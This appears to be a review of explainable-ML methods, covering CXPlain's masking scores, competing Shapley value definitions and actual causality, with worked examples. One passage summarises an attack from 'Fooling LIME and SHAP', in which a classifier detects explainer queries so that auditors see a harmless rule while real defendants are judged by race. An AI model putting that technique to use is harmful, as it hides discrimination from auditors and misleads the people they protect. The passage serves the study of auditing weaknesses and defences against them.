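1. Run f on the full input and record the error, ε = L(y, f(x)), where L is the model's usual loss, such as squared error.
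2. Mask feature i, for instance by replacing it with zero or with its average. Run f again, record the new error εᵢ, and do the same for every other feature.
3. Subtract to get the rise in error, Δᵢ = εᵢ - ε.
4. Divide each rise by the sum of all the rises, ωᵢ = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ, so that the weights sum to 1.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the model predicts 0.9, a squared error of 0.01. Masking each of three features in turn might give these results:

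| Masked feature | Prediction | Squared error | Rise in error | Weight | Weight with negative rises set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.914 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.114 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | -0.0075 | -0.029 | 0 |

Feature 3 made the prediction worse, so its weight is negative and the other two weights sum to more than 1. Schwab and Karlen state that the weights lie between 0 and 1, but the formula does not guarantee this, and they do not explain how to treat negative rises in error. Setting them to zero, as in the last column, is an obvious fix, but it gives a feature that worsened the prediction the same weight as one that had no effect.

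Even when no values are negative, dividing by the sum discards the absolute size of the rises in error. If all the rises in the table were a hundred times smaller, the weights would be the same, and a reader could not tell that masking any one feature hardly affected the error.

The explanation model takes x as its input and outputs estimated weights âᵢ, which are positive and sum to 1. Training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the targets and the estimates,

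KL = Σᵢ ωᵢ log(ωᵢ / âᵢ)

This is zero when the two sets of weights agree and grows as they differ more. For the repaired weights in the table and estimates of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 0.15. Training requires repairing the third weight in some way, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

Computing the targets takes p + 1 runs of the original model for each training example, one with the full input and one with each of the p features masked. To keep p manageable for images, Schwab and Karlen mask square blocks of pixels. Both image tests used a grid of 14 by 14 blocks, so each training image required 197 runs. Once the explanation model is trained, it can explain a prediction in one run, without being given the correct answer.

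Schwab and Karlen acknowledge that the explanation model is unnecessary when the correct answer is known, because the 197 runs give the weights directly. The model is useful when explanations must be fast or when the correct answer is unknown. It never receives the correct answer, y, so when similar inputs have different correct answers, the best it can do is output the average of their target weights.

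To show how uncertain the estimates are, Schwab and Karlen train M explanation models. Each is trained on a bootstrap sample, a set of the same size drawn at random with replacement from the original training data. A feature's score is the median of its M estimates, and their spread gives the uncertainty interval.

### Granger's two assumptions

Granger's definition supports a causal conclusion only if the available information includes every relevant variable and the cause comes before the effect. Observational data cannot in general confirm either assumption. Schwab and Karlen argue that a neural network satisfies both by construction, because it computes its output after receiving its inputs and, on deterministic hardware and software, only the inputs affect the output.

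This is true of the output f(x), but CXPlain scores features by the error, which also depends on the correct answer y. Many things outside the record affect y. For example, whether a pneumonia patient died depended partly on the care they got after admission.

The difference matters for the asthma rule. Suppose a model gives a patient with asthma a risk of 0.05 and would give 0.15 with the asthma field masked. If the patient survived, the correct answer is 0, and masking raises the squared error from 0.0025 to 0.0225, so asthma gets credit. If the patient died, the correct answer is 1, and masking lowers the error from 0.9025 to 0.7225. The error changes by -0.18, so asthma gets a negative score or, after the repair, no credit. Yet the asthma field lowered the prediction by 0.10 in both cases. An engineer who wants to know why the model underestimated the risk of a patient who died would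 need to find this field, but CXPlain would give it no credit.

A peer reviewer made a related objection in NeurIPS's published reviews of *CXPlain* (2019). A feature can switch a classifier from one wrong label to another without changing the error. For example, a classifier might give a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for fox. If masking the cat's collar swaps the probabilities of dog and fox, the usual classification loss stays the same because it depends only on the probability of cat. CXPlain therefore gives the collar no importance, even though it determined the label.

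*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes CXPlain's score as the extent to which a feature causally contributed to the model's output, but defines it by the decrease in error. The asthma and collar examples show that these two quantities can be very different.

### Does masking remove information or change a value?

Granger's criterion compares a prediction made with x to the best prediction that the remaining information allows. The auxiliary predictors of 2018 follow this closely, since each learns to predict without one expert and can compensate by relying on the others. CXPlain runs the same model with one feature's value changed, without retraining it, although the software's documentation describes this masking as a way to "simulate the removal" of features.

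Masking an input and training a new predictor without it can give very different importance scores, as the network that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ shows. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁, and the two inputs agree 90 per cent of the time. Masking x₁ with zero changes the output from 1 to 0 in half of all cases, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. A new predictor trained on x₂ alone would output 0.9 when x₂ is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, for a mean squared error of only 0.09. If the inputs always agreed, the new predictor would make no errors, so x₁ would get an importance of 0, while masking would still give it 0.5.

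Masking an input with zero is therefore an intervention on the network, do(xᵢ = 0), that leaves the other inputs at their actual values. It gives the individual causal effect from the previous section, measured on the error instead of the output. This is arguably better for explaining a particular network than Granger's own criterion, which involves retraining the predictor. A retrained predictor is a different function, and its errors reflect the information in the data more than how the original network uses it.

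But the result of an intervention depends on the replacement value. Schwab and Karlen accept zero where it "has no special meaning", and the software's documentation recommends it as a sensible default for tables and images. In the pneumonia records, masking a dangerous heart rate with zero would make the patient look like one with a normal or unmeasured rate. For most patients, whose recorded rate was already 0, masking would change nothing, so their heart rate could never count as important. The same happens in images where zero means black. A handwritten 3 lacks two strokes that an 8 has, but masking the black pixels in those places with black cannot show that their blackness mattered.

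Another NeurIPS reviewer asked why an average or a zero is a meaningful replacement, and proposed drawing values from the feature's distribution instead. Schwab and Karlen mention this as a possibly more principled alternative. Sampling would avoid giving zero a special status, but it can still produce off-distribution inputs by combining values that rarely occur together.

### Features that can replace one another

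Masking one feature at a time fails when either of two features is enough to produce the output. For example, if the model computes max(x₁, x₂), and both inputs and the correct answer are 1, masking either input with zero leaves the output at 1 because the other input is still 1. The error doesn't increase in either case, so neither feature gets credit, even though masking both would change the output to 0. The normalisation also divides zero by zero.

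An unimportant third feature can then collect all the credit. Suppose the output is

0.9 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1 × x₃

and all three inputs and the correct answer are 1. Masking x₃ raises the squared error by 0.01, while masking x₁ or x₂ alone raises it by nothing. The weights are 0, 0 and 1. Yet masking x₁ and x₂ together would raise the error by 0.81.

Retraining would not solve this. If two features always carry the same information, a predictor without one of them can use the other, so neither adds anything by Granger's criterion. Schwab and colleagues discuss only the opposite case, in which a combination of features improves the prediction and both share the credit equally. Equal sharing works for min(x₁, x₂) when both inputs are 1, because masking either one changes the output to 0. As a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, masking features one by one amounts to assuming that their contributions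 are additive, which is very unlikely in a deep network.

Masking whole blocks of pixels partly solves this problem, because neighbouring pixels are often interchangeable. It does not help with interchangeable features that are far apart, such as the stripes on a zebra's neck and flank. Masking combinations of features is a more general solution, but 196 blocks have about 10⁵⁹ combinations. Shapley values, the subject of the next section, average over all of them in principle. Schwab and colleagues' approach needs less computation because it leaves out only one feature at a time. They attribute the saving to measuring errors instead of outputs, but it would be just as large if they measured outputs.

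### The masking tests

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two image classifiers. One distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s in the MNIST collection with 99.85 per cent accuracy, and the other gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73 per cent accuracy. Each explanation method ranked the pixels of 100 test images. The researchers then masked the top 10 per cent of pixels in the digits and the top 30 per cent in the photographs, and measured how far the classifier's log-odds fell. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 - p)), so a fall in probability from 99 to 50 per cent lowers the log-odds by 4.6. A larger drop means the method found pixels the classifier relied on more.

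They tried two kinds of explanation model: a plain network of fully connected layers and a U-net, originally designed for marking regions in images. On digits, the U-net did significantly better than the plain network (p < 0.001) and was competitive with the best rival, DeepSHAP, which quickly approximates Shapley values for neural networks. On photographs, the U-net significantly outperformed the best rival, LIME (p < 0.01). Simple gradients and Integrated Gradients did relatively poorly on both. The effects were much smaller for photographs, where the plotted scale runs from about -5 to 2.5, compared with up to 30 for digits. Masking parts of a photograph evidently made the classifier more confident in some cases.

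A NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the test favours CXPlain, because the performance measure may be closer to CXPlain's training objective than to what the other methods compute. The formulas support this suspicion. If the correct label has probability p, the usual classification loss is -ln p. The more masking a block lowers p, the more this loss rises and the log-odds fall, so both measures rank the blocks of an image in the same order. CXPlain therefore learns to predict the ranking that scores well on the test, although the test masks many pixels together.

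The test shows that the explanation model can predict the effects of masking on images it has not seen, without their labels. It also checks the rankings by intervening on the classifier, which is better than comparing them with human expectations. But it cannot establish whether masking is the right way to measure importance. A fairer comparison would include a replacement value that none of the methods had used, or a network whose important features are known. The test also omits the obvious baseline, which is to mask each block in turn and rank the blocks by the fall in log-odds. This takes 197 runs per image, far fewer than the 10,000 altered copies that Schwab and Karlen allowed LIME and SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values.

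They also trained an explanation model for a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, that classified short Twitter messages as positive or negative with 76.32 per cent accuracy. They masked a word by deleting it. Words with positive or negative connotations got high scores, but the researchers judged this only by reading examples.

### Speed and uncertainty

CXPlain took about as long per explanation as the gradient methods and was significantly faster than LIME and SHAP (p < 0.001). The gap was wider on photographs because LIME and SHAP run the network thousands of times, and each run takes longer on a photograph. The earlier mixture of experts had shown a similar advantage. Schwab and colleagues reported that it needed 3 seconds of computing time for 100 digits, compared with 982 for SHAP and 2,063 for LIME.

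These figures exclude preparation time. For CXPlain, training the U-net took 499 seconds on digits and 372 on photographs, after the masking runs had finished. Computing the targets for 51 training images takes about as many runs of the original model as explaining one new image with LIME at 10,000 copies. CXPlain therefore suits users who explain many predictions. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that this is the typical user, since people may mostly want explanations for rare failures. Speed matters little for those, and the explanation model may be least reliable on such inputs.

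To test the uncertainty intervals, Schwab and Karlen ranked the pixels of 100 unseen digits by the explanation model's scores and by the actual effect of masking. For the 2.5 per cent of pixels with the largest actual effects, they compared the width of each pixel's interval with its ranking error, the difference between its two ranks. Even with only five explanation models, interval width correlated with ranking error significantly more than the width of random intervals did (p < 0.001), and intervals from 100 models did significantly better than those from five. Schwab and Karlen call the correlation strong in their abstract, but a small p-value is evidence only that a correlation isn't due to chance and doesn't measure its strength.

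The intervals show how much the explanation models disagree about the effects of masking. If all the models learn that masking either input to max(x₁, x₂) alone has no effect, the intervals will be narrow, but the scores will still not reflect the importance of the pair.

### The dispute over the word "causal"

Schwab and Karlen call the scores causal only in the sense that they quantify how much a feature improved the model's predictive performance, and say they do not indicate any causal relationship between the features and the outcome in the real world. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers still found the word "causal" confusing. One had expected Pearl's theory of causality and was disappointed to learn only in the third section that the paper was about Granger causality. The other worried that most readers would expect a paper about interventions, and quoted Schwab and Karlen's response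 that they were not trying to predict the effect of changing a feature's value. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a "solid, well-supported addition" to research on explaining neural networks.

The response is odd, because CXPlain's targets come from changing a feature's value and recording what happens. The method therefore has a stronger claim to Pearl's second level, intervention, than the paper makes for it, as long as the claim is limited to the effect of one replacement value on the network's error. Calling the measure Granger causality adds little, because running the network with a feature masked does not measure how well anyone could predict without that feature.

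### Graphs and time series

In 2021, Wanyu Lin, Hao Lan and Baochun Li adapted the approach to graph neural networks in a method called Gem. These networks make predictions about things connected by links, such as the atoms in a molecule, and pass information along the links. Gem deletes one link at a time, records how much the network's error rises, and uses the links with the largest rises as the target explanation. It then trains a second network to select such links in new graphs. Deleting a link is more natural than setting a pixel to zero, because a graph without that link is still a graph. But if information can reach its destination by either of two routes, deleting a link on one of them may have no effect, just as removing x₁ may not change max(x₁, x₂).

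CXPlain is used to explain a network's predictions, whereas researchers use "neural Granger causality" to discover how time series such as brain signals or share prices affect one another. They train a network to predict each series from the past of all of them, usually with a penalty that pushes unnecessary connections to zero. If the trained network's prediction of series i does not depend on the past of series j, they conclude that j does not Granger-cause i. Early methods trained a separate network for every series, while some newer ones use a single network for all series to avoid learning the same patterns repeatedly. Granger's first assumption is much harder to satisfy here than in CXPlain, because an unrecorded third series may drive two recorded ones.

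## Sharing credit among correlated inputs: the dispute over Shapley values

Masking one input at a time gives no credit to either input of max(x₁, x₂) when both are 1, because the other input keeps the output at 1. The Shapley value avoids this by adding the inputs one after another, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the output. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. When researchers use it to explain a prediction, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

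### The formula

Let v(S) be the output one expects when only the features in the set S have known values. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S)], over all sets S without i

The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the formula reduces to

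φ₁ = ½[v({1}) - v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) - v({2})]

and the same for φ₂ with the numbers swapped. Take max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs at 1, and put in zero for any missing input. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. For 0.9 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1 × x₃, where masking one feature at a time gave x₃ all the credit, the Shapley values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1.

Much of the method's popularity comes from a uniqueness proof. Only the Shapley value has all of these properties: the credits add up to the total, features that add the same to every set get the same credit, a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games. But the proof assumes a function v that assigns a value to every set of features, and a trained network supplies only a function f that needs all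 its inputs. A network that reads 46 fields cannot run on 12 of them, so someone has to decide what to put into the other 34. The dispute over Shapley values is mostly about that decision.

### Three ways to fill in the missing features

Everyone in the dispute keeps the features in S at their actual values, fills in the other features many times, and averages the model's outputs. They disagree about where the filled-in values should come from.

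One option is to draw them independently of the known features, by copying them from randomly chosen training records:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Another is to condition on the known features, which means using only values that occur together with them:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The remaining option needs a causal graph of the inputs. It fills in the values that would result if somebody set the known features in the world:

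v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The two-input network that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ shows how much depends on this. Its inputs agree 90 per cent of the time, and its average output is 0.5. For the input (1, 1), v(∅) is 0.5, and both v({1}) and v({1, 2}) are 1, however one fills in the missing values. Only v({2}) changes. It is 0.5 with independent draws and 0.9 with conditioning. With a causal graph, it is 0.9 if x₂ causes x₁, and 0.5 if x₁ causes x₂ or a common cause explains why they agree. This table gives the resulting credit for x₁ and x₂, in that order:

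| Version | x₂ causes x₁ | x₁ causes x₂ | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditioning | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Causal | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Asymmetric, with conditioning | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 |

Asymmetric Shapley values condition on the known features but use only orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ always comes first and adds 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for x₁.

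The names for these versions are confusing. Many researchers call independent draws "interventional", meaning an intervention on the network's inputs, and use "causal" for interventions in the world.

### The case for independent draws

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v by conditioning. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they approximated them with independent draws. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this was a mistake because averaging over independent draws already gave the right quantity.

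Proponents of independent draws want to explain the network, not the world. Setting some of the network's inputs by hand does not change the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution, including any correlations among themselves. Drawing them independently of the known inputs preserves that distribution. Conditioning lets them shift with the known inputs, which mixes the effect of the known inputs with the effects of the inputs correlated with them. As a result, x₂ can get a credit of 0.2 even though the network does not use it.

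This is consistent with the guarantee that a feature that adds nothing gets zero, because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the guarantee applies to v, not to f. With conditioning, learning x₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so x₂ adds something to v even though the network never uses it.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied health records of 25,535 people and trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model never received body mass index, but conditioning gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other features. Chen and colleagues think this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. They add that there are other ways to find stand-ins,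 such as checking correlations directly.

### The case for conditioning

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead want v(S) to be as close as possible to the prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional average is the best guess because it has the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows only that x₂ is 1 should guess that the two-input network's output is 0.9, since a guess of 0.5 would ignore what they know. On this view, a Shapley value measures how much knowing a feature helps to predict the output, which is a matter of association.

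Aas and colleagues tested several ways of estimating conditional averages on simulated data. They knew how the features depended on one another, so they could compute the exact conditional Shapley values. They compared these methods with Kernel SHAP, which uses independent draws and runs the model on only a sample of the possible feature sets to save time. In a test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the new methods were more accurate than Kernel SHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten skewed features and an ensemble of decision trees, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for the best new method.

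The choice between independent draws and a conditional method can also reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts and sorted the features into twelve groups. For one customer, the group that most lowered the predicted risk under independent draws was the one that most raised it under the conditional method they preferred.

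Aas and colleagues conclude that explanations should take dependence into account, but their simulations can't establish this. The "true" values they compare against are conditional by definition, so the error of 1.182 mostly measures the difference between the two definitions. Janzing and colleagues also test their method against a standard that favors it. They use linear functions and take the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, αⱼ(xⱼ - E[Xⱼ]), which is exactly what independent draws give for any linear function. Independent draws therefore had to come out closer to this standard, as they did in 1,000 runs on smartphone motion data.

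Another weakness of conditioning is that retraining can flip the ranking of strongly correlated features. Suppose retraining the two-input network produces one that outputs x₂ and ignores x₁. It is nearly as accurate, but now x₂ gets 0.3 and x₁ gets 0.2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that switching from independent draws to conditioning doesn't prevent such flips if the two features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. Its experiments used SHAP's independent draws, however, so they don't directly test conditioning.

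### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to independent draws is that, like the averaging in the ACE, they produce off-distribution inputs, some of them absurd, such as a retired person aged 12. According to Chen and colleagues, Frye and his co-authors object to evaluating a model on such "impossible data points". *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), also by Frye and colleagues, defends conditioning as a way to keep explanations within the region where real data lie.

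It helps to consider the extreme case. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always agree, and compare three networks that output x₁, x₂ and the product x₁x₂. All three give the same output for every real record. For the input (1, 1), they get these Shapley values:

| Network's output | Independent draws | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

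Drawing the two inputs independently reveals a real difference between the networks, but only by running them on records that nobody will ever submit. Conditioning cannot distinguish the networks. An engineer who fears that the two inputs might stop agreeing next year needs to know which one the network uses, but this doesn't affect the decision for an applicant whose inputs agree.

A worse problem is that training may not determine what a network does with such records. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) raises this problem for a related method, permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's error rises. Like independent draws, shuffling breaks the link between that feature and the others, so the model has to extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data.

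For a linear regression, this does little harm. Hooker and his co-authors show that the expected rise in total squared error is

2β̂ⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ - x̄ⱼ)²

where β̂ⱼ is the feature's fitted coefficient and the sum measures how widely its values spread. Given the coefficient, the correlations with other features make no difference. But a linear model extends the same straight line beyond the data, whereas a flexible model such as a neural network can do almost anything there. The paper's subtitle states the cost of avoiding extrapolation: variable importance "requires at least one more model". That extra model could be one retrained without the feature, or one that predicts plausible replacement values from the other features.

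Researchers are still working on this problem. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three replacements for free shuffling. One uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of features that preserve the correlations in the data. They report that their methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation, but all three depend on describing the correlations well, which is also the difficult part of conditioning.

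### Hiding a bias from LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone could deliberately exploit off-distribution inputs. They imagined an adversary who wants to use a discriminatory classifier and knows that an auditor will check it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the classifier on many altered copies of a record, and these copies often look different from real records.

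The adversary first creates altered records in the same way as the explanation method and trains a detector to tell them from real ones. The classifier then has two parts:

e(x) = b(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and h(x) otherwise

A classifier can apply a biased rule to real records and a harmless rule to altered ones. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the biased rule can depend on race alone, while the harmless rule depends on an invented feature unrelated to race. Real defendants then get decisions based on race, but LIME and SHAP mostly query altered records, so their explanations mostly describe the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues found that extremely biased classifiers could get innocuous explanations this way. *SHLIME* (2025) is one of the later attempts to build a defence.

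The explanations are little use to an auditor who wants to know how the classifier treats defendants, even if they are arguably correct about the inputs that the methods tried, where e behaves harmlessly. The attack works to the extent that the detector recognises altered records, so good conditional sampling should make the attack harder. But conditioning would also give credit to every feature correlated with race, so the auditor still couldn't tell from the scores whether the classifier used race itself.

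### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues think neither version is right in general. They call independent draws "true to the model" and conditioning "true to the data". They ran two tests, one supporting each version.

For the first test, the researchers trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. This was bound to happen, because for this kind of model, a feature's independent Shapley value is the fall in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The test also edits fields in a record, which an applicant cannot do.

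In the second test, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and often keeps only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 than ranking them by independent Shapley values, because conditioning gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped.

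This is better evidence than the loan test, because the 40 genes were known independently of any definition of credit. It supports using conditioning to choose candidate genes for further experiments. It doesn't make conditional credit causal, because a gene that is only correlated with one of the 40 also gets some credit. When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, independent draws also recovered more of the 40.

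If the choice of Shapley value depends on the purpose, readers need to know which one a paper used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper reporting Shapley values name the version it computes.

### Adding a causal graph

Filling in missing features with independent draws amounts to experimenting on the network, while conditioning on the known features reflects associations in the data. Neither method can show a rejected applicant whether getting a diploma would help. To include the effects of such a change, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, fill in the missing features by intervening in a causal graph of the world.

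Causal Shapley values split each feature's credit into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in expected output when the feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the other missing features stays the same. The indirect part is the change that results when that distribution shifts in response. Drawing the missing features independently of the known ones captures only the direct part. In the loan example, if diplomas (x₂) raise earnings (x₁), the diploma's credit of 0.2 is entirely indirect.

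Few people could draw a complete causal graph for a real dataset, so Heskes and colleagues require less information from the user. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the remaining correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from the features influencing one another. If they come from a common cause, setting one feature doesn't affect the others in its group, so the method draws the others' values independently of it. If the features influence one another, the method draws those values conditional on the feature that was set.

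Independent and conditional Shapley values are special cases of causal Shapley values. When all the features are in one group, the causal values equal the independent ones if the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional ones if the features influence one another. But using independent draws to explain the network, as Janzing and colleagues do, doesn't require believing in a hidden common cause.

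Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict daily rentals from the long-term trend, the season and the weather, and assumed that the trend comes first, then the season, then the weather. Two days in 2012 had almost the same temperature and similar predictions:

| | 10 October | 3 December |
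|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 13 | 13.27 |
| Predicted rentals | 6,117 | 6,241 |

With independent draws, the Shapley values for the two predictions were similar and gave almost all the credit to temperature, even though 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and the causal values divided it between season and temperature.

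Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, citing psychological research suggesting that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They may be right, but the example has no correct answer to check against, and they acknowledge that studies with users are still needed.

### Root causes and the order of features

Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed the asymmetric version in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). They drop the rule that features that add the same amount to every set must get the same credit, because they think this rule can hide known causal relations. If the user allows only orders in which causes come before effects, the root causes get credit for everything that follows from them. This is why diplomas get 0.4 and earnings only 0.1. Heskes and colleagues accept that this may suit a clear sequence of events, where people tend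 to blame whatever started it.

They also identify two problems, one of which appears in the last column of the table of versions. If family background explains both diplomas and earnings, neither feature comes first causally, so the asymmetric version uses both orders. Because it conditions on feature values, it gives the diploma a credit of 0.2, although getting a diploma would change nothing.

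The other problem is that the credit given to each input can jump. For example, a network might compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, from two independent coin tosses. When the output is 1, each input gets 0.25. If the user then adds an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero, the data and the network stay the same, but x₁ must now come first. x₁ alone gives no information about the output, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 0.5. Heskes and colleagues confirmed the jump by training 100 small neural networks on such data. Their own causal values change smoothly as the arrow's strength approaches zero.

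### Where the graph comes from

All this assumes that the causal order is known. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both causal and asymmetric Shapley values, leaves it to the user to specify that order.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which tests which features are independent of one another once others are known. These tests often fail to determine the direction of an arrow. With just two correlated features, we cannot tell from the data which column of the table of versions applies, so the diploma's causal credit could be 0.2, as in the first column, or 0, as in the others.

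Other recent work refines how to assign credit once the graph is known. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assigns credit to the graph's arrows, then gives each feature the total credit of the arrows that leave it. It also distinguishes causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output, f(X), from a similar measure called do-Shapley values, which explain the real outcome, Y. The difference matters most when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

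### Suppressor variables

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, examine a case of this kind. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfasts average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25. What people eat for breakfast has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes.

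A good model should still use C. For a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 66 per cent after a breakfast of 60 grams but only 7 per cent after one of 80 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. C is a suppressor variable, meaning that it does not predict the outcome by itself but helps remove noise from another feature. In the causal graph, breakfast and diabetes both point to glucose. Glucose is therefore a collider, a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it makes breakfast and diabetes associated.

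Take the patient with a reading of 135 and a breakfast of 80 grams. The expected probabilities, using conditioning, are

v(∅) = 0.15, v({C}) = 0.15, v({G}) = 0.37, v({C, G}) = 0.07

Breakfast therefore gets ½(0.15 - 0.15) + ½(0.07 - 0.37), or about -0.15, and glucose gets about 0.07. A reader might mistake the negative value for evidence that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe consider such credit spurious. They replace it with cc-Shapley values ("cc" stands for "causal context"), which observe the feature in question but intervene on the features that are already known:

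E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] - E[Y | do(S)]

Setting the glucose reading by hand removes its dependence on both breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast then carries no information about diabetes, so its credit is 0. Glucose keeps its credit of 0.07, and knowing about breakfast still helps to interpret the reading. Other causal versions do worse by this standard. The values of Heskes and colleagues still treat breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because they explain the model's output, which breakfast affects. Do-Shapley gives both features zero credit because neither causes diabetes, so it does not reflect that glucose is informative.

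Whether the -0.15 is a mistake depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the patient's health. Raising the breakfast field from 60 to 80 lowers the output of a good model, and a doctor checking the model should want to see this. Independent draws also give a large breakfast negative credit, for the same reason. Suppressors therefore differ from the unused x₂ in the two-input network, which gets credit only because of conditioning. As with the asthma rule, it is a mistake to read an effect on the model's output as an effect on the patient's health.

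cc-Shapley values have costs of their own. They treat the feature in question differently from the rest, so they no longer add up to the prediction: here they sum to 0.07, while the prediction is about 0.08 *below* average. They also require the causal graph, and Martin and Haufe assume that it has no hidden common causes. Scoring every feature alone would avoid both requirements and would also give breakfast nothing, but it would miss features that matter only in combination, like the inputs of XOR.

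In a second artificial example, conventional Shapley values made a high body mass index look like evidence against diabetes, even though it raised the risk in the equations that generated the data. The cc-Shapley values had the expected sign. Martin and Haufe also compared the two methods on real measurements of eight proteins, using a published causal graph. For two of the three proteins they discuss in detail, the conventional values differed from the simple association with the target protein, while the cc-Shapley values stayed closer to it. That fits their account of colliders, but real data provide no independent record of how much credit each protein should get.

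## Finding the actual causes of a decision when inputs depend on one another

Shapley values give every feature a share of the credit. Someone refused a loan may want to know only which facts about them, had they been different, would have changed the decision. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents a method for finding these facts in networks with a few dozen yes-or-no inputs. Like causal Shapley values, the method needs a causal model of the inputs, but it returns sets of features instead of scores. The paper is a preprint from August 2026, still under review.

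### What counts as an actual cause

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when a backup would have produced B anyway. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The test therefore doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause, even though it broke the bottle.

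Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published definitions of an actual cause in 2001 and 2005 to handle such cases, and Halpern simplified them in 2015. His version keeps the but-for test but lets us hold some other facts, called a contingency, as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whatever actual facts we hold fixed. The older definitions also allowed contingencies that never happened, such as Billy not throwing, and needed an extra condition to avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause.

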